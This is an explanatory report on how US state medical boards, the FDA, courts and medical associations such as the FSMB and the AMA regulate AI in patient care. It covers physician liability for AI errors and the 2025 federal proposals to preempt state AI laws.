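# Medical associations, state medical boards and state authority over AI in patient care

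## Who regulates doctors and medical AI in the United States

In the United States, state governments license doctors, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products. Artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care can fall under both, because a doctor who consults a diagnostic program is practising medicine and the program may be a medical product. Courts also have a role, because patients who are harmed can sue.

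Most American doctors now have some contact with AI at work. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national association of physicians, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reported that 81 percent used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. That slightly overstates use, because in the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81 percent is the share reporting "any awareness or use". ("Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI, chosen to stress that it assists physicians.) It includes the 72 percent who named at least one use and the 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so 72 percent is the better figure to compare with 38 percent, though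 the comparison is still rough because the AMA has since lengthened its list of uses. More physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39 percent) than to help with diagnosis (17 percent, up from 12 percent in 2024).

### Why the states license doctors

The Constitution gives the federal government particular powers and leaves the states a general one, which lawyers call the police power. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), describes it as the general power of governing, which includes regulating for public health, safety and welfare.

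The U.S. Supreme Court tied medical licensing to this power in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). A state law of 1882 required every practitioner to hold a certificate from the State Board of Health. A doctor could qualify by holding a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, having practised in the state for ten years, or passing an examination. Dent had practised in the town of Newburg only since 1876, about six years, and the board did not consider his college in Cincinnati reputable. He practised without the certificate, and a court fined him fifty dollars.

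Dent argued that his profession was a kind of property and that the law took it away without due process. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on a licence from an authority that can. "No one has a right to practise medicine without having the necessary qualifications," he wrote. A state could set demanding conditions as long as they related to the profession and a candidate could meet them through reasonable study. It could also add conditions as medicine advanced, which could include rules about how doctors use tools invented since the 1889 decision.

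In 1903, Justice Brewer wrote in *Reetz v. Michigan* that a state's power over medical qualifications "is not open to question". But Dent had challenged his own state's law, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could override a state's medical rules.

States use the power through medical practice acts, which define the practice of medicine, set out who may do it and give a board the job of enforcement. In New York, *Article 131*, on the State Education Department's website, defines the practice as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, injury or other physical condition, and reserves it to people with a licence or other authorisation. The definition depends on what someone does for a patient, whatever tools they use, so a doctor who reaches a diagnosis with the help of software is still practising medicine.

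### What a medical board can and cannot do

A state medical board licenses physicians, investigates complaints about them and disciplines those who break the rules. According to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, board members are volunteer doctors and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, and licensing fees fund the work. Some boards are independent while others are part of a larger body such as a state health department, and their powers vary. A medical licence covers medicine in general rather than a particular specialty, so a doctor does not ordinarily need a board's separate permission to start using an AI tool.

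Medical boards spend much of their time on quality of care. The North Carolina Medical Board had 65,005 licensees and opened 3,938 cases in 2025, its most ever in a year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The main allegation in 1,545 of those cases was substandard care unrelated to prescribing. Far fewer cases lead to sanctions. The Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 13 physicians at one meeting in December 2025. Four of its orders concerned the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician would do in the same circumstances.

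A state medical board has authority only over the people it licenses. It cannot approve a diagnostic program, make a company change one or take one off the market. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the boards' own association, the FSMB, states that boards "do not regulate tools or technologies", only the physicians who use them. Boards can still influence how software is used, since few doctors will use it in a way that could lose them their licence.

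### Whom the FSMB and the AMA represent

The FSMB and the AMA both publish national positions on AI, and neither can compel anyone to follow them.

The FSMB is a non-profit organisation that speaks for the boards, which are state agencies. Its policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, draws members from each of the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards, according to the FSMB (2024). (Osteopathic physicians hold a DO degree rather than an MD, and some states license them through a separate board.) An FSMB policy has legal force only if a legislature or board adopts it as law or rules, but lawyers still read the policies closely. Amy Joseph and Jeremy Sherer of the law firm Orrick wrote on JD Supra that the 2024 guidance was nonbinding but showed how a range of boards were likely to think, since the committee behind it included people from nine boards.

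The American Medical Association (AMA) represents the doctors whom state medical boards regulate. It describes itself as convening more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the urgent-care journal JUCM, reported that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted new AI policies at its 2026 annual meeting. Those policies set out what the association will argue for. A board's job is to protect patients, if necessary from their doctors, while the AMA defends the profession, so the two can be expected to differ on questions such as who pays for a software error.

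### What the FDA regulates

The FDA's power over products comes from a different part of the Constitution, the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, as Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* explains. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, which can include software.

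The same Act keeps the FDA from regulating how doctors practice medicine. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section that Congress added in 1997, nothing in the Act limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease". A doctor may therefore use a program for a purpose that its maker never submitted to the FDA. Because the FDA does not license practitioners, the state judges whether that use was good medicine.

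The FDA reviews riskier devices more closely. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that most AI devices so far have fallen into Class II, for moderate risk, and reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, based on a comparison of their intended use, technology and performance. A novel product of low or moderate risk can use the de novo route instead. Class III devices carry the highest risk and need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence.

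These procedures examine a device at one point in time, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps updating. Congress responded in 2022 by letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) put it at 1,614 in September and noted that none used generative AI, which composes new text or images.

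A lot of medical software is outside the FDA's authority. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed administrative programs, electronic patient records and certain wellness apps from the legal definition of a device. It also removed some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about patients. This software is excluded only if the professional can independently check the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exclusion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

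The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it revised in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now refrain from enforcing device rules against a program that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

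Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency assessment" for generative AI devices, loosely inspired by how physicians train and take exams. This would bring the FDA, which reviews products, closer to the work of a licensing board. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts were uneasy about the agency's authority over devices able to do a doctor's job.

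### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption, and Adkins and colleagues describe two forms. In express preemption, Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from making or enforcing certain rules. Congress considered a proposal of this sort in 2025, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

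In implied preemption, a federal statute does not expressly override state law, but a court infers from its structure and purpose that it does. Federal regulation may be so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. Or a state law may conflict with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Courts decide whether federal law displaces state law by looking at what Congress intended. In areas that states have traditionally governed, the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress did not intend to displace state law unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". This presumption should help the medical boards, but it is hard to say how much, because the Court has applied it unevenly. A 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. Several federal appeals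 courts have since taken that view, but one still applies the presumption even then in fields that states have historically regulated.

Federal law on medical devices already has an express preemption clause, which bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court counts the duties that judges enforce in lawsuits as requirements, so the clause can block a patient's claim against a manufacturer as well as a state regulation. States may still enforce duties that match the federal ones.

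A device maker's protection from patients' lawsuits depends heavily on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part cleared through 510(k), for which the FDA had mainly checked equivalence to an older product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred claims over a catheter that had premarket approval. Most AI devices came through 510(k), so their makers probably have the weaker protection.

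### A diagnostic error, followed through the system

Suppose an emergency doctor suspects a blood clot in a patient's lung and orders a scan. A program reads the scan and reports no clot. The doctor accepts the result and sends the patient home without checking further. The next day the patient collapses, and a second look at the scan shows the clot.

The program analyses a medical image, so it is a device, and its manufacturer must report serious injuries that the device may have caused. The FDA can examine whether the program still performs as it did at clearance, and whether a later update went beyond the changes in the manufacturer's plan. In serious cases it can order a recall. It may find nothing wrong, because no such program catches every clot and a single miss can be consistent with the performance the agency accepted. The FDA cannot discipline the doctor or compensate the patient.

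If the patient complains to the state medical board, the board investigates the doctor, and the program stays on sale whatever the board decides. The board considers whether a reasonably competent emergency physician, faced with these symptoms, would have relied on the program alone. If not, it can reprimand the doctor, or restrict, suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. A doctor who used the program sensibly but was unlucky may face no sanction.

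A patient who wants compensation has to go to court. In a malpractice suit, the patient must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The device clause should be little help to the doctor, since it concerns requirements for devices rather than a physician's conduct. The clause could matter if the patient also sued the manufacturer over a defective product. It is unclear how a court would divide the blame. Joseph and Sherer, writing on JD Supra, described the vendor's share of responsibility as uncertain and debated. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules came first.

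If the program had read the doctor's notes instead of the scan, suggested several diagnoses to the doctor and explained its reasons for each, it might have met the Cures Act's criteria for software that is not a device. The manufacturer would then not have to file a device report, and it could not invoke the device preemption clause. Oversight would be left to the medical board and the court, neither of which examines software before a doctor uses it.

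## What the medical boards and the AMA say about AI in patient care

### The FSMB's guidance of April 2024

The FSMB set out its position on AI in guidance that its House of Delegates adopted in April 2024. The FSMB and the law firm McDermott Will and Emery began the work with a symposium in November 2019. A taskforce then advised the FSMB to treat AI as a tool of medical practice and to start with the duties of doctors who choose to use it. The FSMB's chair, Jeffrey Carter, later gave the subject to the Ethics and Professionalism Committee, led by Mark Woodland of Pennsylvania's medical board. Eric Eskioğlu of the Health Management Academy and Sara Gerke of Penn State Dickinson Law worked with the committee's board members as outside experts.

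The committee doubted that regulators could write rules for particular AI applications fast enough to keep up with the technology. It relied instead on four long-standing principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. On that basis it offered seven principles of its own, each with recommendations:

1. Transparency and disclosure. Boards should require doctors to be open about their use of AI, under guidelines that do not create needless paperwork.
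2. Education and understanding. The FSMB and medical educators should find teaching materials on AI for doctors, boards and patients.
3. Responsible use and accountability. Hospitals and insurers that select AI tools should teach doctors about them and share performance reports. Developers should design tools that boards can audit.
4. Equity and access. All patients should be able to benefit from AI, and the FSMB should help to tackle algorithmic bias.
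5. Privacy and data security. Developers must protect patients' data, and doctors should be able to tell patients how others will use it.
6. Oversight and regulation. Boards must keep their power to discipline doctors who misuse AI, and should check how their state defines the practice of medicine.
7. Continual review. Boards should keep updating their guidelines and regulations as AI changes.

Several of these recommendations are for developers, hospitals and insurers, which do not have to follow them. But if developers do not make their software auditable, a board may struggle to judge whether a doctor was right to trust it.

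The FSMB expects an AI tool's risk to patients to rise as its functions come closer to medical practice, and it wants boards to give a doctor's use of the tool more scrutiny as that risk rises. Recommending a treatment, for example, is much closer to practising medicine than scheduling appointments is.

This scale could make some clerical tools look safer than they are. An AI scribe only writes up the consultation, but if it leaves out an allergy, the next prescription could hurt the patient. The FSMB covers this risk separately by requiring doctors to review records that AI has written. Boards already discipline doctors for inadequate records, which were the basis for 6 percent of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

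### Following, rejecting and explaining AI advice

Under the FSMB's guidance, a doctor who consults an AI tool has to respond to its advice. For example, if the tool recommends a blood thinner for a patient who recently had a bleeding ulcer, a doctor who prescribes the drug should be ready to give a medical reason. Following the advice without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

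A doctor who rejects the program's advice should record why, and be ready to defend the decision if the patient later develops a clot. The reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. Whatever the doctor decides, the medical record must show how the doctor used the program's output.

Such records could hurt doctors in court. In *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, Payne (2024) quoted Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, on how damaging it would be for a jury to hear that a doctor had ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. Some doctors may respond by following advice they doubt or by not consulting the tool at all.

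Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a recommendation. The FSMB opposes an outright ban on these "black box" tools because they may still help patients a great deal. It says doctors should offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the algorithm arrived at its output, though not a step-by-step explanation, and should explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. A doctor can justify a decision by checking the recommendation against the patient's symptoms and the published evidence. Interpreting the algorithm is much harder, and if nobody can follow how it works, the doctor's interpretation may be little more than a guess.

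The FSMB also wants doctors to get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in the patient's care, because the tool may take in the patient's data. Doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, what the tool can and cannot do, and what happens to the data. They must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves, so a list of risks and benefits written by AI is not informed consent. Asking patients about each AI program would take a lot of time in a hospital that runs dozens of them. The FSMB leaves it to the boards to write disclosure rules that avoid this burden.

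### How far the boards' authority reaches

The FSMB warned boards against "regulatory overreach", meaning regulating things outside their purview, which would include the software itself. But it wrote that boards "must retain the authority to discipline" doctors who use AI inappropriately, particularly as AI systems become more autonomous. It advised boards to examine how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, so that they can keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

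Boards already have the authority to discipline doctors, but the phrase "human or otherwise" is harder to reconcile with the warning about overreach. Kristi Kung, who chairs the healthcare regulatory practice at the law firm DLA Piper, asked whether boards would now license AI and so regulate its developers, as the wording seemed to suggest. The FSMB did not respond to Payne's request for comment.

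The FSMB may have meant something narrower. Under a definition like New York's, a company whose program diagnoses and prescribes might already be practising medicine without a licence. A board could want the law to make clear whether it is, without wanting to license any software. Either way, only the legislature can widen the definition.

### The AMA's principles

The AMA has had a policy on AI since 2018, when its members mostly thought of AI as medical devices and decision support. Generative AI led it to revise that policy. In November 2023 its board approved principles on oversight, disclosure, liability, privacy and insurers' use of AI. MDedge reported that the AMA's delegates debated the subject intensely at their 2024 annual meeting, failed to reach consensus and put off the decision until November. The resulting policy, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in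 Health Care*, is dated November 2024, and the AMA has since added to it.

The AMA directs most of its demands at developers, insurers and federal regulators. In the 2024 document, it complained that generative AI tools such as ChatGPT fell well outside the definition of a regulated device and that the FDA's principles on transparency were not mandatory. When it released the 2023 principles, it called for regulation that lets only safe, unbiased and clinically validated products reach the market. But it opposes new liability for doctors. For example, it supported a federal ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but fought the part of the rule that makes doctors responsible for "reasonable efforts" to detect and reduce it.

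The AMA's position on disclosure is less demanding of doctors than the FSMB's. In a brief for state legislators, the AMA (2024) suggested that what patients need to know depends on the risk and on whether a physician checks the output. Software that schedules appointments, or drafts notes for a doctor to correct, may call for less disclosure than a message to a patient that AI wrote alone. The FSMB asks for patient consent before a doctor uses an AI tool in care, and makes no exception for output the doctor reviews.

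The same brief covers health insurers' use of AI to decide what they will pay for. If a program recommends denying care, the AMA wants the case reviewed by a physician in the relevant specialty who is licensed in the state where the patient would receive the care. It also wants the patient's own doctor to be able to discuss the case with that physician before the insurer issues a denial. State licensing matters because it gives the reviewer professional duties that software does not have.

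The AMA is stricter than the FSMB about opaque tools. Its House of Delegates has called for "explainable" clinical AI, which the AMA defines as tools whose explanations physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes a policy on decision support software that the association added in 2026. Under this policy, the AMA will work on standards for showing doctors the evidence behind a recommendation, which may include the sources and strength of that evidence. The FSMB would accept a useful tool that nobody can fully explain, as long as the doctor can justify relying on it, while the AMA expects the developer to supply more of the explanation.

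### The August 2026 framework on the physician's role

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA accepts that individual tasks will change and that some work can move to other clinicians, to patients or to software, but it argues that patients will still rely on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

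The framework also gives physicians a central role in defining which work should stay under their leadership. Physicians know the work best, but they also have an interest in keeping it.

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) covers the framework, which the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society, alongside an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA the same week. In that article, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, and that keeping a human involved may make care worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". But the five tasks included diagnosing and prescribing treatment, which New York law counts as practising medicine. The framework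 cites no clinical evidence that software cannot match a physician's judgment, so its claim about accountability is stronger than its claim about judgment.

### The case for tying responsibility to a licence

Both organisations can make that claim without showing that doctors diagnose better than software. A licence places duties on a particular person. After an injury, a board can ask the doctor to justify trusting a recommendation, and the doctor knows while treating the patient that they could lose their licence over a poor answer.

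Nobody can question or discipline a program in this way. A coalition of groups made this point to the FSMB in July 2026, in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). "No software application holds a medical license," they wrote, adding that no AI system takes on a professional's ethical duties. In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy on the same subject, which it summed up with the answer "Not AI" in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

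A doctor's duties also apply from the first day a tool is used, whether it is a general-purpose chatbot or a cleared device, without any new legislation. Companies face pressure too, since patients can sue them and hospitals can stop buying from them. But a product that works well for most patients can still be wrong for one, and a doctor who knows that patient may notice.

The argument for holding doctors responsible is weaker when they have no way of noticing a problem, because holding them responsible protects patients only if they could have acted differently. The FSMB and the AMA disagree about such cases.

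### The disagreement over liability

The FSMB wrote that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The AMA had sent a letter commenting on a draft in March 2024. According to the AMA's *March 22, 2024* (2024), a bulletin on state policy, the letter praised the draft for stressing that patients and physicians should know when they are dealing with AI, and for recognising that developers have a role in transparency. It also suggested changes on transparency, education, and accountability and oversight. James Madara, then the AMA's chief executive, wrote that the association's priorities included limiting the risks to physicians as well as patients.

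The AMA made its objection public soon after the FSMB adopted the guidance. In mid-May 2024, its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, told a symposium at Stanford that the FSMB was creating a new duty and wanted physicians to be "solely liable" when AI harmed a patient. He said the AMA believed in "shared liability". He told TechNation that the developer, the vendor or the buyer would often be best placed to prevent the harm, and that putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

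Ehrenfeld overstated the FSMB's position. The committee wrote "ultimately" rather than "solely", gave developers and hospitals tasks too, and presented its advice as existing duties applied to new tools. Boards also do not award compensation. But he had some reason to worry. Kung told Payne that standards of care matter in malpractice litigation as well as in discipline, so a patient's lawyer could quote the guidance against a doctor. Cohen, too, was surprised by how much the FSMB emphasized physicians. He thought hospitals should carry some liability if they bought or introduced AI badly. He also mentioned developers, though he saw obstacles to suing them.

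In comments on the White House's AI plan, the AMA also argued that fear of liability slows the adoption of AI by making physicians hesitate. That may well be true in individual cases, but the AMA's own surveys show that use roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the law on liability remained unsettled.

The AMA's 2023 principles, as quoted by Medical Economics, called for physicians' liability to be limited and to follow "current legal approaches to medical liability". In October 2026 the AMA went further and published a brief that gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the health systems that deploy AI. Its central argument, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others build and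 deploy it. Bruce (2026) noted in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require the buyer of a product to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues.

Two weeks later the AMA called for new federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible for harmful errors by any product it requires doctors to use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI products. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA not to impose monitoring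 burdens out of proportion to a product's risk.

### A doctor who could not have detected the error

In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation that the doctor may be unable to verify. Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use a program that recommends drug doses. A patient's kidneys have started to fail, but a software fault keeps that morning's blood test out of the program and off the doctor's screen. The program recommends a dose suitable for healthy kidneys. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient is badly hurt.

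Read literally, the FSMB's guidance makes this doctor accountable for the injury. In practice, a board would probably take no action, because a competent colleague looking at the same screen would have prescribed the same dose. The guidance therefore works better as a rule for discipline than its broad wording suggests. It works less well when a hospital requires doctors to use the AI, as this one did, because the FSMB reasoned that a physician who "chooses to use AI" accepts responsibility for responding to its advice. The guidance also does not specify who should compensate the patient.

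Under the AMA's proposal, the doctor would have legal protection and the patient would claim against the vendor, and perhaps the hospital. That would put the cost on the organisations best able to find and fix the fault. But the patient's claim could fail. Bettelheim described a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Until the law on this is settled, protecting the doctor without making anyone else liable could leave the patient with no one to sue. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, since liability insurance normally pays only when the company is liable.

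The doctor in this case might not gain much from the shield. A malpractice claim would probably fail anyway, because the doctor met the standard of care. The main benefit would be avoiding the lawsuit.

The shield would matter more if the blood test were missing from the program but one click away in the patient's record, where most careful doctors would have looked. The FSMB would hold the doctor responsible, but a loosely written shield might protect the doctor for having used the program as intended. The AMA would then have weakened the accountability that patients can expect from physicians under its August framework. Legislators could limit the shield to doctors who also met the standard of care, but those doctors already have a good defence.

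## The federal preemption proposals and how medical organisations answered them

From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of their proposals. The proposals covered AI in general rather than medicine specifically, but the broadest would have stopped states from enforcing rules on chatbots that advise patients and on software that helps insurers refuse claims.

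### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with AI. The same section barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell thought they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

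The definitions were broad. "Automated decision system" meant any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would include a lot of medical software that few doctors think of as AI, such as a statistical score used to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse.

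The bill exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that this exemption was a late change before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill also exempted laws that met these conditions:

1. The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as licensing so that they can adopt it more easily.
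2. The law places no substantive requirement on AI, including requirements about design, performance, documentation or civil liability. There were two exceptions: requirements under federal law, and requirements in a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
3. Any fee or bond is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The bill joined the conditions with "and", so a law apparently had to meet all of them. Negligence law would fail the first because it does not exist to promote AI. *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act's Proposed Moratorium On State AI Legislation* (2025), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, treated the conditions as alternatives, so a generally applicable law would be safe if it met only the second. Although the bill's text does not say this, the drafters may have intended it, since the words about generally applicable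 laws would otherwise protect very little. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* called the exceptions vague and found it unclear whether states could still enforce laws that were not written about AI.

Courts might have left such laws in force by reading the main clause narrowly. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that if judges found the wording ambiguous, the presumption against preemption might lead them to apply the clause only to laws directly about AI. But not every court still applies that presumption to express preemption clauses like this one.

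### Three state rules under the House text

Suppose a doctor copies a drug dose from an AI program without checking the patient's recorded allergies, and the patient has a severe reaction. The state medical board reprimands the doctor for falling below the standard of care, as it would if the dose had come from an old handbook. Because the medical practice act regulates the doctor and sets no requirements for the software, a court would probably find that the moratorium did not apply. If the court did find that the reprimand regulated AI, the board would need the court to read the moratorium's exceptions as Sheppard Mullin does.

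Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, expected that anyone facing enforcement of a state law could sue to prevent it by invoking the moratorium. A doctor facing discipline might try this even with a weak claim, and the lawsuit might delay the case.

A board would have been more exposed to a preemption challenge if it had written rules specifically for AI. The FSMB's 2024 guidance advises doctors to record why they rejected a program's recommendation. If a board had made that advice a binding regulation, a doctor could have argued that it was a documentation requirement that applied only to AI. The board could have answered that the duty fell on doctors rather than on software, or it could have dropped the regulation and relied on the ordinary duty to keep adequate records.

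The second rule is a duty to tell patients that AI wrote a message, which California imposes through AB 3030. Under that law, a clinic that uses generative AI to send patients clinical information must, with few exceptions, include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider. Sheppard Mullin listed it among the laws that the moratorium would block. A law about how clinics may use AI looks like a way of "otherwise regulating" it, even though California could have argued that the duty falls on clinics. The law also does not cover messages from conventional software, so it would not count as generally applicable.

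A legislature might have kept the rule in force by extending it to every automated message. McDermott Will & Emery expected some states to respond this way, passing laws that covered far more technology than AI. Without such a law, a board could still have disciplined a doctor who deliberately misled a patient about who was writing, if the state had a general rule against deceiving patients.

A ban on AI therapy would have been the easiest of the three to challenge. If a state banned companies from offering psychotherapy by AI and fined those that did, it would struggle to show that it treated comparable products alike, because the bill compared AI with other "models and systems" and hardly any conventional software can hold a therapeutic conversation. The state could argue that it requires a licence from anyone who offers therapy, but that argument compares AI with people, which the bill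 did not do.

The ban would have survived if the state had made violations a crime. That would have given legislators a reason to criminalize conduct for which a fine might be enough. Where unlicensed practice is already a crime, prosecutors could also have tried to use the licensing law against the company.

### The Senate's version and its defeat

The moratorium was in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but is supposed to contain only budgetary measures. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio supported the idea but told Fortune (2025) he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure. The Senate's text, released on 5 June, therefore required states to accept the moratorium in order to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. Public Citizen objected that states would have to choose between protecting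 their residents and getting them internet access.

By 29 June the text had changed again. Arnold and Bullock reported that the new version cut the moratorium to five years and tried to spare laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and performers' voices and likenesses. It exempted generally applicable laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. They expected a lot of litigation over that phrase, but thought judge-made common law was unlikely to fail the test because it is so general, which would have helped patients bringing malpractice claims. A statute that covered all software but in practice mostly affected AI companies would have been easier to challenge.

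On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The rest of the bill became law three days later.

### The AMA's letter of June 2025

The AMA wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders on 20 June, while the moratorium was still in the bill. The AMA's national policy bulletin, *June 20, 2025* (2025), lists the moratorium among the letter's subjects, after Medicaid, insurance coverage and medical student loans, and before Medicare payments to doctors.

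*Senate budget-reconciliation bill risks worsening access to care* (O'Reilly, 2025), an article for the AMA's news service, quoted the AMA's "serious concerns" about barring state regulation of AI "without additional federal action to create guardrails" for how companies design, develop and deploy it. The AMA also warned that federal agencies using unregulated AI could expose patients' health information, and that federal health programmes could deny patients critical care.

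The AMA objected to banning state rules while there were no adequate federal ones, but it did not defend state authority over medical AI as such. A federal law with strong guardrails would meet the objection, although the AMA does not commit in the passage to supporting one that overrode the states.

The AMA had a practical reason to want state laws kept in force, since it was lobbying state legislators to restrict insurers' use of AI. Sheppard Mullin expected the moratorium to block laws including California's SB 1120, which stops health insurers from using AI to deny coverage without enough human oversight.

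State medical associations also lobbied the Senate on the bill that June. The Indiana State Medical Association (ISMA) reported that a coalition of them had written about Medicaid cuts, student loans and Medicare payments. None of the recommendations ISMA listed concerned AI, but that is weak evidence of the associations' views on it, because they were commenting on the Finance Committee's part of the bill and the moratorium was in the Commerce Committee's part.

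The FSMB published its 2024 guidance a year before the House vote, so the guidance is not evidence of its view on the moratorium either. In it, the FSMB demanded that boards keep their power to discipline doctors, but this does not show whether it opposed the moratorium, which would probably have left ordinary discipline intact.

### The case for uniform national rules

Moreno made the basic argument for national rules when he told Fortune that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". If twenty states each required a different disclaimer on a program that answers patients' messages, a small company selling it to clinics would have to pay lawyers to follow twenty sets of rules. That cost would be about the same however many customers the company had, so it would be harder for a small firm to bear than a large one. The company might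 skip the less populous states, and if the program is good, patients there would wait longer for help it could give them.

The argument for preemption is most persuasive for rules about the software itself, because conflicting state performance requirements could force a company to make several products instead of one for the whole country. It is weaker for rules about doctors' conduct, because doctors already need a licence from each state where they practise and have to know its rules.

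In 2025 the patchwork of state laws mostly did not exist yet. The AMA's *Aug. 29, 2025* (2025), a bulletin on state policy, counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care that year, a sharp increase on 2024. The bills covered insurers' use of AI, clinical tools, chatbots and disclosure, among other things, but states had enacted only a small fraction of them. An expert commentary in Tech Policy Press added that recent state laws tended to be narrow, such as those on mental health chatbots, so many developers might not have to comply with any of them. Physicians were also adopting AI rapidly, which suggests that state laws were not holding it back much.

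The AMA accepts part of the case for national rules. In a July 2025 statement on the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported federal regulation to set national standards for the safety and performance of medical AI, with the states playing "a key role in implementation, oversight, and addressing region-specific concerns" (AMA, 2025). It also asked federal and state governments to coordinate closely to avoid fragmentation.

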